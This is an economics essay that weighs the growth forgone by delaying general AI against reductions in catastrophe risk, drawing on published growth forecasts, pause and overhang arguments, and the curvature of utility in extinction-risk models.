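The formula holds the set of automated tasks fixed. Jones and Tonetti also simulate what happens as the set grows and automation speeds up research. If machines keep improving as they have across American business since 1950, growth rises from 2% to only 2.5% by 2075. If all machines improve as quickly as computers have, growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. Jones (2026) updated these figures about a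 month later in a talk, *A.I. and Our Economic Future*. Growth on the slow path now eventually reaches 3.0%, and the fast path's figure of just below 10% rises to 13%.

These economists also get explosive growth once machines can do everything, but they disagree with Epoch AI about how much has to be automated first. Potlogea and Ho get growth above 20% with 30% of tasks automated. In the working paper *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), Jones argues that growth will accelerate only after the vast majority of bottlenecks have gone. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, also traces most of the disagreement to how much automation is needed.

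Jones and Tonetti's slow path assumes that machines will improve at their historical pace. General AI is a reason to think they won't, so the slow path isn't really a forecast for general AI. The historical estimates also rely on asking ChatGPT which tasks firms automated in each period, which Jones and Tonetti call a heroic measurement. If the true rate of automation was half what ChatGPT reported, machines' yearly productivity growth could have exceeded people's by as little as 0.1 percentage points, instead of at least 3.6. Their fast path is closer to the growth that a narrow-only policy would hold back.

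The growth boost from general AI is the difference between growth with it and growth without it. Jones suggests that electricity, engines and computers may have kept long-run growth at 2% when it would otherwise have slowed, and that AI might do no more than keep it there for a while longer. If growth would have fallen to 1% without general AI, then general AI adds one percentage point a year even though measured growth stays at 2%, and delay would forgo that addition.

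### Asking both camps the same question

The best way to separate views about AI from views about the economy is to ask everyone to assume the same AI capabilities. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey that did this, run for the Forecasting Research Institute between October 2025 and February 2026. It included 69 economists, 52 people who work in AI companies or AI policy, 38 forecasters with exceptional track records, and 401 members of the public. Respondents took about eight hours on average to complete it.

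In the "rapid" scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030, and does them as cheaply and reliably as people do now. Autonomous AI researchers do years of work in months or days, and robots can help in any home or factory. This is close to general AI with good robots added. Economists gave the scenario a 14% chance, but that number doesn't matter here because the growth forecasts assume the scenario happens.

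| Median forecast of yearly US GDP growth, 2045–2049 | All things considered | Rapid scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| Expert forecasters | about 2.5% | 4.0% |
| AI industry and policy specialists | 3.0% | 5.3% |

The difference between the columns is one point for the economists and 2.3 points for the AI specialists. These figures probably understate the growth boost a little, because the first column already allows for some chance of rapid progress. Forecasts of labour productivity allow a cleaner comparison. The economists expect it to grow 4.0% a year by 2050 in the rapid scenario and 2.0% in the slow one, where AI remains an assistant. But they also expect fewer people to work in the rapid scenario, so income per person would rise by less than output per worker. Together, these forecasts suggest that the typical economist thinks general AI would add between one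 and two points to annual growth.

Economists forecast little extra growth even if AI surpasses people at most tasks, most often because new technologies take decades to spread, as electricity and personal computers did. They also mentioned ageing populations, trade wars and shortages of energy and chips. Some considered that unrest or existential risk might reduce GDP. That last reason is a problem for a break-even calculation, which needs a growth forecast that assumes humanity survives and counts the risk separately.

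No group's median was close to 30%, although some of the AI specialists forecast growth well above 10%. Karger and colleagues found that disagreement over long-run growth came mostly from different views about what very capable AI would do to the economy, and less from different views about how quickly AI would improve. Faster AI progress may therefore not persuade economists to accept the high forecasts.

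The survey has weaknesses. Only 90 economists completed it, and those in the final sample were younger and less often cited than the group the researchers invited. They had never seen an economy with such AI, so they were extrapolating, and their forecasts were much more uncertain than the medians suggest. For the rapid scenario in the late 2040s, the typical economist's range ran from 1% to 7%.

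### What the productivity figures can tell us

Productivity statistics don't help much yet. Karger and colleagues give a 2025 baseline of 1.94% annual growth in American output per worker and 0.97% in total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital. Neither figure is historically unusual. The information technology boom of the late 1990s added about 0.65 percentage points a year to total factor productivity growth. Economists in the survey expect AI to add about half that by 2030, and the same amount by 2050.

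Job market data are just as hard to interpret. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found a 13% relative fall in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI. Researchers in Denmark saw similar falls but found no link to whether a firm used AI. Even a clear rise in productivity would mostly be evidence about the tools that firms already use. It would rule out the lowest forecasts, but it wouldn't show whether machines that can do most human work would add two percentage points to annual growth or twenty.

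### Converting the forecasts to one unit

The table lists every forecast as percentage points added to yearly output growth. Some of the original forecasts are for total factor productivity, which understates the effect on output because higher productivity also leads firms to invest more. Aghion and Bunel correct for this with a multiplier of about 1.5, and the OECD's paired figures imply the same multiplier. The table's figures for Acemoglu, the ECB, and Aghion and Bunel include it. The low end of the IMF's range is its published figure, and the high end is that figure with the multiplier. For forecasts of total growth, 2 percentage points are subtracted, or 3 for the GATE model because it covers world output. Cunningham's own table omits this subtraction and lists Korinek and Suh's forecast of 18% growth as 18 extra points.

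| Forecast | Points added to yearly growth | Horizon | Assumes general AI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 0.1 | Ten years | No |
| Penn Wharton Budget Model | 0.15 | To 2035 | No |
| IMF, Europe | 0.2–0.3 | Five years | No |
| Dallas Fed, middle path | 0.3 | To 2050 | No |
| ECB, euro area | 0.4 | Ten years | No |
| OECD, most exposed countries | 0.4–1.3 | Ten years | No |
| Aghion and Bunel | 1.0 | Ten years | No |
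| Goldman Sachs | 1.5 | Ten years after wide adoption | No |
| Baily, Brynjolfsson and Korinek | 2.8, then 1 | Ten years, then lasting | No |
| Jones and Tonetti, past patterns | 0.5 | By 2075 | No |
| Karger and colleagues, economists | 1–2 | Late 2040s | Nearly |
| Karger and colleagues, AI specialists | 2.3 | Late 2040s | Nearly |
| Jones and Tonetti, pace of computers | About 8 and rising | By 2040 | Increasingly |
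| GATE model with frictions | 9 | When AI can do 40% of tasks | Not yet |
| Korinek and Suh | 16 | Full automation within 20 years | Yes |
| Growiec and Prettner | 18–28 | After full automation | Yes |
| Davidson; Erdil and Besiroglu | 28 or more, at odds of 30% and about 50% | This century | Yes |

A government that used a figure from the top of the table would misjudge the cost of a narrow-only policy. Those forecasts are for today's tools. They include savings that people might partly keep under the policy, since it permits narrow AI, and they leave out most of what general AI would add.

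Forecasts also differ in how long the boost to growth lasts. The break-even formula assumes that it starts at once and lasts for all 40 years, while most of the modest forecasts describe a gain that builds up for ten years and then stops growing. For someone with 40 years left, Goldman Sachs's 1.5 points for a decade is worth about as much as a permanent boost of 0.7 points.

At the high end, a slow start greatly reduces the loss from delay. Suppose the boost climbs steadily from zero to eight points over the first ten years and then stays there. A ten-year delay that forgoes half of the boost loses 6.7 years of consumption, compared with 14 under a constant eight-point boost, and the break-even risk reduction, before the factor (1 − p), falls from 4.6 points to 2.2. Rapid growth might also raise consumption less than output at first. With GATE's default settings, the world immediately invests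 about a fifth of its output in AI, and people can't consume that fifth. The constant boosts used below therefore tend to overstate the loss from delay.

### Four values for the growth boost

The rest of the calculations use four values, each as a constant addition to growth of 2% a year.

| Growth boost | Growth with general AI | Income after ten years, compared with no AI | Where the value comes from |
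|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 points | 2.1% | 1% higher | Acemoglu's forecast, converted to output |
| 1 point | 3% | 10% higher | Economists' median in the rapid scenario |
| 8 points | 10% | 2.1 times as high | Jones's thought experiment about general AI; the fast path in Jones and Tonetti by 2040 |
| 28 points | 30% | 11 times as high | The usual threshold for explosive growth |

The two middle values deserve the most weight. Economists who assumed very capable AI gave answers close to the lower one. Jones and Tonetti get about the higher one when every machine improves as fast as computers have, even with strong bottlenecks, and the GATE model produces a similar value with added frictions.

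The value of 0.1 comes from a forecast about today's tools. It would be right for general AI only if machines that can do most intellectual work added almost nothing to growth, so it is mainly useful for showing how little risk reduction would justify a delay in that case. The value of 28 comes from a forecast about general AI, but it is hard to believe over 40 years. After 40 years of 30% growth, income would be about 36,000 times as high as today's, and no one has shown that land, energy and raw materials would allow that.

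## Estimating what a narrow-only policy forgoes, and whether it is recovered

If general AI would add eight percentage points to yearly growth, a ten-year delay would forgo only part of that boost, because narrow AI would supply some of the growth in the meantime. The economy might also make up some of the loss afterwards. The reference case assumes that the policy forgoes half of the boost and that the economy never makes it up. Both assumptions are guesses, and other plausible guesses can change the break-even risk reduction more than tenfold.

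No published measurement of the share forgone seems to exist. Charlie_Guthmann (2026), in *How much "benefit" does a pause/pace cost us?*, asks what the world would lose if developers stopped training new frontier models but could still adjust the existing ones, improve the software around them and build companies on them. Charlie_Guthmann does not answer the question and had not seen a great analysis of it. People have instead published arguments about where AI's value will come from.

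### Why the share depends on the growth boost

Suppose narrow AI would add half a percentage point to yearly growth. A narrow-only policy then forgoes half of general AI's boost to growth if that boost would be one point, and about 94% of it if it would be eight points.

The reference case uses one half for every boost, so with an eight-point boost it credits narrow AI with four extra points of growth a year. That is more than any of the forecasts for tools like today's. The table shows the effect of other shares, with everything else as in the reference case. (Break-even figures from here on leave out the factor (1 − p).)

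| Share forgone | Boost of 0.1 points | 1 point | 8 points | 28 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.13 | 0.88 | 2.1 |
| 0.5 | 0.07 | 0.67 | 4.6 | 11 |
| 0.9 | 0.12 | 1.2 | 8.5 | 23 |
| 1 | 0.14 | 1.3 | 9.6 | 26 |

Better chips and algorithms help both kinds of AI, so anyone who expects a lot from general AI should expect more from narrow AI too. But the two boosts need not rise in proportion. If narrow AI added half a point no matter how powerful general AI turned out to be, the break-even reduction would be 8.9 points for the eight-point boost and 25 points for the 28-point boost.

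### The case for a small share

A narrow-only policy forgoes only a small share of AI's value if most of that value lies in medicine, science and other fields where specialised tools can do the important work. Among proponents, Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, comes closest to saying how much of the value narrow AI would keep. In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2023) wants governments to hold back AI that combines autonomy, generality and high capability, and to encourage AI tools instead. He writes in the ninth chapter, *Engineering the future*, that "we may lose surprisingly little" of the benefits. People have barely begun to use the systems they already have, and many of the most capable ones, such as those for scientific prediction, are narrow. Aguirre also argues that physics and medicine already have researchers who could make good use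 of better tools. He accepts that cures for diseases would take longer and that this is a real loss, but he doesn't estimate its size.

Aguirre's rule is also looser than a narrow-only policy. It allows general systems up to human level and passive systems that answer questions, and Aguirre still expects AI to displace a great many workers under it. Plan A, from Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, is even looser. Under it, the United States and China would delay superintelligence. According to 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending* (2026), growth would still roughly double every year during the slowdown, and only 8% of Americans would have paid work by the mid-2030s. Such a policy might forgo a small share of a very large boost, but only because it permits AI that a narrow-only policy would hold back.

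Other proponents list benefits without adding them up. *We don't need AGI for an amazing future* mentions self-driving cars, automated production and cures for most diseases, and rates AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes, as worth much more to humanity than language models. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) supports optimism with the technical argument that a system concentrating on one task can typically improve more at it than one that has to spend capacity on unrelated tasks.

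That helps explain why a narrow tool can be excellent, but estimating growth also requires knowing how much of the economy such tools would reach. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* points out that copywriters, whose work AI can already do, are about 0.17% of American workers. Developers would need a great many tools, each with its own development costs, to cover most of the workforce one occupation at a time.

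The share forgone could also change during the delay. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) proposes a long moratorium that would permit narrow AI for problems in biology and medicine, and more uses as researchers came to understand AI better. If the share started at one and fell steadily to zero over ten years, the break-even reduction for an eight-point boost would be 4.8 points, almost the same as if the share stayed at one half.

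### The case for a share near one

The share is close to one if most of the value comes from automating ordinary work of every kind. Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* argues that it does, using American productivity data. Output per worker grew about 1.9% a year from 1988 to 2022. R&D funded by private firms contributed about 0.2 percentage points of that, and publicly funded research perhaps as much again, so together they explain only about a fifth of the growth. About half came from giving workers more equipment and buildings, and much of the rest from better management, practice and the spread of existing knowledge.

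Employers also spend about 20 times as much on labour in general as on research labour. Epoch AI estimates that a 1% increase in all labour raises output by about 0.6%, around five times the effect of a 1% increase in research. Official data may miss some of the benefits of research, but Epoch AI estimates that even if research caused all the growth in total factor productivity, a 1% increase in research would raise output by only 0.3%, half the effect of the same increase in labour.

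These figures allow a rough estimate of the share forgone. Suppose general AI expands research and all other work by the same proportion, while narrow AI expands research just as much but nothing else. Narrow AI then provides between a sixth and a third of the gain, so the share forgone is between 0.67 and 0.83. For an eight-point boost, the break-even risk reduction is 6.2 to 7.9 points.

This estimate could be wrong in either direction. Narrow tools can also do some ordinary work, such as driving, which would lower the share. But they probably can't take over research completely, which would raise it. Epoch AI judged that, of 14 tasks medical scientists do, abstract reasoning alone was enough for six, and for only one of the five most important. The others require work such as handling tissue samples and directing studies. On this view, by the time AI can do all of a researcher's job, it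 can do most other jobs too.

Research also plays a small role in a more recent model, at least at first. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) simulates the American economy to 2030 as AI takes over tasks in office and professional jobs and speeds up research. In the extreme scenario, GDP is 32.4% higher than it would be without AI, but the stock of ideas is only 0.61% larger. In the modest scenario, the figures are 1.6% and 0.07%. Even if each extra 1% of ideas raised output by a full 1%, research would account for at most about 4% of the gain in either scenario. Korinek and colleagues think the model probably understates the contribution of research, because it omits some of the feedback between research and automation. New ideas also build up slowly, so research would matter more over the 40 years of the reference case.

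*Will explosive growth stem primarily from AI R&D?*, a reply to Epoch AI, argues that companies may automate AI research unusually early because AI researchers are expensive, their field has few regulations, and one brilliant idea can make up for many bad ones. If that is right, research could matter far more than it has in the past. But a system that can do AI research by itself is close to general AI, and a narrow-only policy would presumably forbid it, so the share forgone would be larger. One commenter adds that a cure for cancer would be worth more to people than its effect on GDP. That is true, and such a benefit belongs in a count of lives saved because growth figures mostly omit it.

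Partial automation may also deliver less than a proportional share of the benefits, because the tasks left to people limit total output. In a 2022 essay on the British Treasury's hopes for AI, Anderson-Samways argues that narrow AI may leave education and health care largely unchanged.

The formula from Jones and Tonetti shows how large this effect might be. If narrow tools did half of all cognitive work, the 19% gain in GDP would fall to about 8%, so half the automation would bring only 43% of the benefit.

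One half is a fair guess for the share forgone if general AI adds about one percentage point to annual growth. If it adds eight or more, these arguments support a share between two-thirds and nearly one, so the reference case probably understates what the policy forgoes.

### Three paths after the delay

When the delay ends, the income gap could close at once, and people would lose only the extra consumption they missed during the ten years. The gap could also stay constant, as in the reference case, or keep widening because growth stays lower. The table's last row assumes that growth stays at its rate during the delay for the remaining 30 years.

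| After the delay | Loss in years of consumption | Boost of 0.1 points | 1 point | 8 points | 28 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap closes at once | share × boost × T²/2 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 1.5 |
| Gap stays constant | share × boost × T × (H − T/2) | 0.07 | 0.67 | 4.6 | 11 |
| Growth stays lower | share × boost × H²/2 | 0.16 | 1.5 | 11 | 30 |

Immediate catch-up cuts the break-even risk reduction to about a seventh of the reference case, while permanently lower growth more than doubles it. With immediate catch-up and an eight-point boost, a policy would be justified if it lowered the risk of catastrophe by just one percentage point.

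For the larger boosts, though, immediate catch-up is hard to imagine. As soon as the delay ended, incomes would have to jump by 49% with an eight-point boost and quadruple with a 28-point boost. A slower recovery would still lower the break-even reduction a great deal. If the eight-point gap closed evenly over ten years, the economy would have to grow at 14% a year instead of 10%, and the break-even reduction would be 1.3 points. If closing the gap took the remaining 30 years, the break-even reduction would be 2.6 points.

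The gap can also close because the richer economy slows down. Forgoing half the boost for ten years puts a society five years behind in the gains from general AI. If those gains eventually run out, for instance because energy or land becomes scarce, the delayed society reaches the same limit five years later. Suppose a 28-point boost lasts only until people are 100 times as rich as they would have been without AI. The break-even reduction is then about 5.1 points, less than half of the reference figure, even though the delayed society never grows faster than the early one did.

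### What happened when other technologies were held back

Some AI researchers expect a pause to create an overhang, meaning a build-up of unused capacity that lets a technology advance suddenly once the pause ends. AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* examines several hundred graphs of technological progress for a case where progress stopped for an external reason and then quickly returned to its old trend. It found no good example.

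The land speed record came closest to catching up with its earlier trend. Progress stopped in 1939 with the war, while engineers kept developing jet engines for aircraft. In 1963 a jet-powered car broke the record for the first time, and the record rose very rapidly for two years before stalling again just short of its pre-war trend.

Other cases look even less like catch-up. Americans drank less after Prohibition than before it, which doesn't suggest that alcohol had suddenly become much cheaper, although the researcher could not find comparable cost data. Biologists stopped all experiments with recombinant DNA in 1974, replaced the ban with strict guidelines a year later, and still work under tighter rules than before the ban. Advocates of nuclear power hope that looser regulation would bring construction costs back to their 1960s level, but they don't expect costs to fall to where the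 1960s trend would have taken them by now.

We can learn little about whole economies from these cases, because each involved a single technology with little effect on national income. Countries such as West Germany and Japan, the usual examples of economic recovery, grew very fast after the Second World War, but they could copy or buy technology already in use elsewhere. If the whole world delays general AI, no economy will have more advanced technology for others to copy or buy.

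AI Impacts also argues that temporary bans often last, which is a reason to take the third path seriously. The coalition that won the ban still exists when the ban is due to expire, while the industry that opposed it has less money and influence. Strictly speaking, an extension lengthens the delay rather than slowing growth afterward, but people lose the same income either way.

### Idle hardware and unused ideas

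AI could still recover faster than those technologies did. Under a narrow-only policy, manufacturers would keep improving chips, since narrow AI needs them too, and researchers would keep finding better algorithms. When the policy ended, developers could use ten years of improvements at once and skip the intermediate models they would otherwise have built.

Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, models part of this process. A lab's computing power doubles every six months whether or not the lab pauses, and quadrupling the amount used for research doubles the speed of research. Without a pause, the lab needs 18 months to get from AI that fully automates software engineering to AI that beats top experts at virtually everything. If it pauses for the first 12 months, it restarts with four times the computing power. Gan's equations imply that it then finishes about five months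 late instead of 12. If the pause begins in month 12, when there is less work left to speed up, the lab finishes about nine months late.

The model isn't very useful for estimating the effect of a ten-year delay, because computing power would grow about a millionfold in that time. But it does show that the lab can't save more than the 18 months the work would have taken anyway, so AI of that kind would still arrive at least eight and a half years late.

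Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* describes a much faster restart. Plan A would freeze AI software from about 2030 while computing power grew roughly a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase makes AI's rapid self-improvement about five times as fast. If the agreement collapsed, that process would therefore run 25 times as fast in 2033 and about 600 times as fast in 2040. Developers could also immediately use algorithms that the agreement had banned. (Such a fast restart might be more dangerous, which matters for how long a delay should last.)

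These estimates assume that a pause leaves the supply of chips and ideas mostly intact. *Against "argument from overhang risk"* replies that a pause would reduce demand for nearly everything that advances AI, including chips, algorithms and teams of skilled people. Some steps also have to happen in order, so catching up could take nearly as long as the original progress would have. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* adds that developers learn from each large training run how to do the next one, and that successful models bring in the money, data and staff for their successors. It concludes that AI would recover some, but not all, of the lost ground after a pause.

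A narrow-only policy would do less damage of this kind than a ban on all AI, because companies would still buy chips and employ AI researchers. But even if general AI caught up completely with where it would have been without the delay, incomes would take longer to catch up. By then, an economy without the delay would have spent years investing its extra income in factories, computers and research, and its firms would have learned how to use general AI.

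## Valuing survival against extra consumption

How much a lasting income gap matters depends on how much people would have benefited from the extra consumption. The figures above assume logarithmic utility. Many economists think the value of extra consumption falls faster than this as people get richer, and if they are right, a delay sacrifices much less welfare. With a curvature of 2, the break-even risk reduction for an eight-point boost falls from 4.6 percentage points to 1.1.

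In two economic models of how much extinction risk a society should accept in return for growth, higher curvature makes people much more cautious. But at a curvature of 2, the models' cutoff risks differ by a factor of thousands, mostly for reasons unrelated to AI.

### How long to run a dangerous machine

In the simpler of the two models in Jones's 2024 journal article *The AI Dilemma*, a planner chooses only how many years' worth of a risky AI to use. Each year of use brings growth g and a probability δ of extinction. To keep the algebra short, Jones assumes that all the growth and danger arrive at once, and that survivors then consume the same amount every year forever.

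One more year of AI raises consumption in all later years by g. It also adds a chance δ of losing those years, each of which is worth v years of consumption. The extra year is worthwhile while δ × v is smaller than g, so the planner should run the AI until

**v = g / δ**

The size of the population and the discount rate drop out, because they multiply the gains and the losses equally.

The value of a life-year, v, rises as people get richer, so the planner eventually has a reason to stop the AI. If the AI brings 10% growth and a 1% yearly risk of extinction, the planner should run it until v reaches 10. Under logarithmic utility v is 6 + ln(c), where c is consumption relative to today's, so v is 6 now and reaches 10 when consumption is 55 times today's level. That takes 40 years of AI and carries the 33% risk of extinction worked out earlier. Survivors' gain would be far larger than the rise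 in American income per person since 1870, which is about 18-fold by Jones's figures.

At a yearly risk of 2%, the target value is 5, which is below today's 6, so the planner leaves the AI off. At 1.5%, the planner runs it for a little under seven years, with a total extinction risk of about 10%. At 0.5%, the planner runs it for 140 years, and the total risk rises to 50%. With logarithmic utility, a lower yearly risk makes extinction more likely overall because the planner runs the AI for so much longer.

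With a curvature of 2, v is 7c − 1, which rises much faster and reaches 10 when consumption is only 57% above today's level. At a 1% yearly risk, the planner therefore stops after 4.5 years and accepts a 4% chance of extinction. With a curvature of 3, the planner stops after 2.4 years and accepts a 2% chance.

The same rule gives different answers for rich and poor people. With a curvature of 2, people who consume half the American average value a life-year at 2.5 years of their own consumption, and people who consume twice the average value it at 13 years. The poorer group would accept 10% growth at a yearly risk of 2%, and the richer group would refuse it. In SIEPR's *At what point do we decide AI’s risks outweigh its promise?*, Jones similarly suggests that poorer countries may tolerate more risk because an extra thousand dollars is worth more to them.

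### The ceiling on welfare

Jones's other model, described earlier, is the all-or-nothing choice between adopting AI at a one-off risk and never having it. Consumption grows at 2% a year without AI, and half of the model's 2% effective discount rate reflects ordinary mortality. The table shows how the cutoff risk depends on curvature.

| Curvature | AI brings 10% growth | AI brings infinite consumption at once |
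|---|---|---|
| 1.01 (almost logarithmic) | 35% | 93% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% |

A person may turn down infinite wealth over a 10% risk because utility has an upper limit at curvatures above 1. With a curvature of 2, a year of life is worth 7 − 1/c, which is 6 at today's consumption and can never exceed 7. The average American already has six-sevenths of the maximum welfare that consumption can provide, and ordinary growth will supply part of the rest without AI.

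For infinite consumption, Jones's formula for the cutoff risk separates these two effects:

**cutoff risk = 1 / (1 + (γ − 1)v) × 1 / (1 + (γ − 1)g₀/r)**

Here g₀ is growth without AI and r is the effective discount rate. The fraction containing v is the share of the maximum that people do not yet have, which is one-seventh at a curvature of 2. The fraction containing g₀ is the part of that share that ordinary growth would not provide, which is half when growth and the discount rate are both 2%. Half of one-seventh is 7.1%, and no larger risk could be justified if AI's only benefit were to make people richer.

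Growth of 10% a year captures about two-thirds of that possible gain. Jones told SIEPR that such growth "would be just as good as a singularity", the moment when growth becomes infinite. This is roughly right at curvatures of 2 and 3 but wrong for nearly logarithmic utility, where moving from 10% growth to infinite consumption raises the cutoff from 35% to 93%.

If curvature is 1 or less, utility has no upper limit, and the planner would accept any risk short of certain extinction in return for infinite consumption. Jones finds this unappealing, and it's a good reason to distrust logarithmic utility at extremely high incomes. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) summarizes the model as showing that explosive growth outweighs the danger only if utility is nearly logarithmic or people expect to live much longer. Longer lives matter because, when curvature is above 1, extra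 consumption can raise the utility of each year only up to a limit, but extra years can still add to the total.

Jones mentions that waiting until the risk falls may be better than adopting AI now or never adopting it, but does not model a delay.

### Why two papers differ by a factor of thousands

Growiec and Prettner compare a world growing at 1.75% a year with one in which AI has taken over the economy and growth is between 5% and 40% a year. They assume that if the AI's goals conflict with human welfare, everyone dies at once. The planner discounts future welfare at between 0.2% and 5% a year, and the curvature of the utility function ranges from 0.7 to 2.

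In their preferred case, with a curvature of 1.5, growth of 30% and a discount rate of 3%, the cutoff risk is 0.28% (0.0028% is a misprint). The cutoff is 45% with logarithmic utility and about 0.001% with a curvature of 2. With a curvature of 0.7, their planner would usually accept any risk short of certainty.

Jones's cutoffs also fall as curvature rises, but much less. Jones gets a cutoff of 4.9% at a curvature of 2 and growth of 10%. Growiec and Prettner's utility function, with Jones's growth and discount rates, would give a cutoff of about 0.0007%, roughly 7,000 times lower.

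Jones fits the value of being alive to what people pay for safety. In Growiec and Prettner's model, it follows from the curvature of the utility function and the ratio of today's consumption to the minimum needed to survive.

The multiple of about 47,000 given earlier is an inference from the paper's results. With logarithmic utility, the cutoff depends only on the growth rates, the discount rate and the logarithm of starting consumption. Solving for that logarithm in four widely spaced cells of the paper's table gives 10.76 each time, the logarithm of about 47,000. The same number reproduces the published cutoffs at curvatures of 0.7, 1.5 and 2 in the cells checked, so it is very probably the value used in the paper. The life-year values that follow from it are also inferences.

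| Curvature | Implied value of a life-year, in years of consumption | Published cutoff risk | Cutoff risk if a life-year is worth 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | 45% | 59% |
| 1.5 | 430 | 0.28% | 16% |
| 2 | 47,000 | 0.001% | 7.8% |

The last column is an original calculation that keeps Growiec and Prettner's growth of 30% and discount rate of 3%. It shows that curvature explains only part of their caution. In their preferred case, using Jones's value of a life-year raises the cutoff from 0.28% to 16%. The change also makes their planner less cautious about delayed extinction. At a curvature of 1.5, the planner would accept AI that was certain to kill everyone only if it did so at least 196 years after taking over, or at least 63 years with a life-year worth 6.

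Valuing a life-year at 430 or 47,000 years of consumption doesn't fit the way people behave. Someone who values a life-year at 6 years of consumption would give up about 0.06% of their consumption for the rest of their life to remove a 1-in-10,000 chance of dying today. Growiec and Prettner's utility function implies that people would give up about 4% at a curvature of 1.5 and about 82% at a curvature of 2. The latter is far more than people give up to avoid so small a risk.

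The multiple of 47,000 may come from measuring consumption in dollars a year and setting the minimum at one dollar, but this is only a guess. No one can live on a dollar a year, and with a minimum of $2 a day and consumption of $47,000 a year, the multiple would be about 64. With a curvature of 2, a life-year would then be worth about 63 years of consumption, still ten times Jones's figure.

Jones's function has the opposite problem. With a curvature of 2, it gives life zero value at one-seventh of average American consumption, or about $5,700 a year using Jones's figure for that average. Huge numbers of people live on less than that and plainly want to go on living. A function with the same curvature at every income apparently can't fit both what Americans pay for safety and the fact that very poor people value their lives. But general AI would make people richer, so the function has to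 be accurate at today's average income and above, where Jones's version is the better choice. Its weakness at low incomes is a reason not to use it to decide what people in poor countries should accept.

The choice between these two values greatly changes how much risk reduction is needed to justify a delay. In the reference case with an eight-point boost and a curvature of 1.5, the break-even reduction is 2.0 percentage points if a life-year is worth 6 and about 0.03 points if it is worth 430. Under Growiec and Prettner's value of 430, almost any reduction in risk would justify a ten-year delay.

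The papers' results are much closer with logarithmic utility, and one of Growiec and Prettner's results for that case helps explain what is lost by delaying AI. Their planner would accept a 45% chance of extinction to get 30% growth. Yet once that growth was available, the same planner would give up 87.5% of consumption forever to remove a 10% chance of extinction. These two choices are consistent because consumption that grows 30% a year increases eightfold in about seven years, so giving up seven-eighths of it forever is the same as reaching every future living standard about seven years later.

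### The reference case with other curvatures

The table below gives break-even risk reductions, in percentage points, for the reference case with different curvatures. A life-year at today's income is worth 6 years of consumption in every row, so only the value of extra consumption changes.

| Curvature | Boost of 0.1 points | 1 point | 8 points | 28 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.09 | 0.92 | 12 | 95 |
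| 1 (reference case) | 0.07 | 0.67 | 4.6 | 11 |
| 1.3 | 0.06 | 0.56 | 2.8 | 3.6 |
| 1.5 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 2.0 | 2.1 |
| 2 | 0.04 | 0.38 | 1.1 | 0.85 |
| 3 | 0.03 | 0.23 | 0.45 | 0.27 |

Curvature matters little to someone who expects general AI to add one percentage point to growth, because every answer in that column is below one percentage point. For someone who expects 28 points, it matters more than any other input, since the answer ranges from about a quarter of a percentage point to 95 percentage points.

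With a curvature of 2, the break-even reduction is lower for the 28-point boost than for the eight-point boost, even though a delay forgoes more growth when the boost is larger. The reference case forgoes only half of each boost, so with the 28-point boost, a society that delays still grows at 16% a year. By the end of the decade its people are five times as rich as today. Without the delay they would be 20 times as rich, but with a curvature of 2, people at either level of wealth are already close to the maximum utility.

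Under the 28-point boost, people lose 1.8 years of present consumption during the delay, compared with 1.2 under the eight-point boost. After the delay, they lose only 0.5 years, compared with 1.7 under the eight-point boost. The income gap never closes, but it soon makes little difference to how well off people are. In year 20, a person in the delayed society is worse off by 0.07 years of present consumption under the eight-point boost and by less than 0.01 under the 28-point boost.

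This reversal depends on narrow AI supplying half of the boost, which is hard to believe when the boost is 28 points. If the policy forgoes the whole boost, the larger boost again requires the larger risk reduction. At a curvature of 2, the break-even reductions are 2.7 points for the eight-point boost and 3.2 points for the 28-point boost. Under logarithmic utility, they are 9.6 and 26 points.

At a curvature of 2, the loss from a ten-year delay is also limited. Even if general AI would make everyone infinitely rich the day it arrived, and the policy left people with ordinary 2% growth for ten years, the break-even reduction would be about 3.3 percentage points. A person who accepts a curvature of 2 and the other reference assumptions, and who is confident that a delay would remove four percentage points of risk, therefore does not need to know which growth forecast is right.

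### Measuring curvature

Economists estimate curvature from how people save, invest and insure themselves, from tax systems, and from surveys of happiness. The estimates vary by method, but most are above 1.

The happiness surveys come closest to measuring how much better life gets as income rises, which is what the break-even calculation needs. *The Marginal Utility of Income* uses six sets of surveys, covering over 50 countries between 1972 and 2005, and estimates curvatures between 1.19 and 1.34, a narrow range for such different surveys. But the estimates depend on an assumption about how answers on a happiness scale correspond to welfare. If moving from 8 to 9 on a ten-point scale is a bigger improvement than moving from 4 to 5, the true curvature is lower than estimated.

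Evans (2005) uses income tax rates instead. If governments design taxes so that everyone gives up the same amount of welfare, the extra tax they charge the rich shows how little they think the rich will miss the money. Tax systems in developed countries imply an average curvature close to 1.4. Evans concludes that the British Treasury's value of 1 is too low. But tax rates also reflect lobbying, elections and worries that people will work less, so they are weak evidence about welfare.

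The largest body of evidence concerns risk. A person with high curvature will pay a lot to avoid a gamble over income, because losing a given amount would hurt more than gaining it would help. *People Are Less Risk-Averse than Economists Think* (Elminejad, Havranek and Irsova, 2022) collects 1,021 estimates of curvature from 92 studies of how spending and investment returns move together. The raw average was 7.5 in economics journals and 45 in finance journals. Researchers are more likely to publish large, statistically significant estimates than small or negative ones, and correcting for this lowers the averages to about 1 in economics and between 2 and 7 in finance. The journal version, *Relative Risk Aversion* (2025), also finds that publication bias inflates the estimates.

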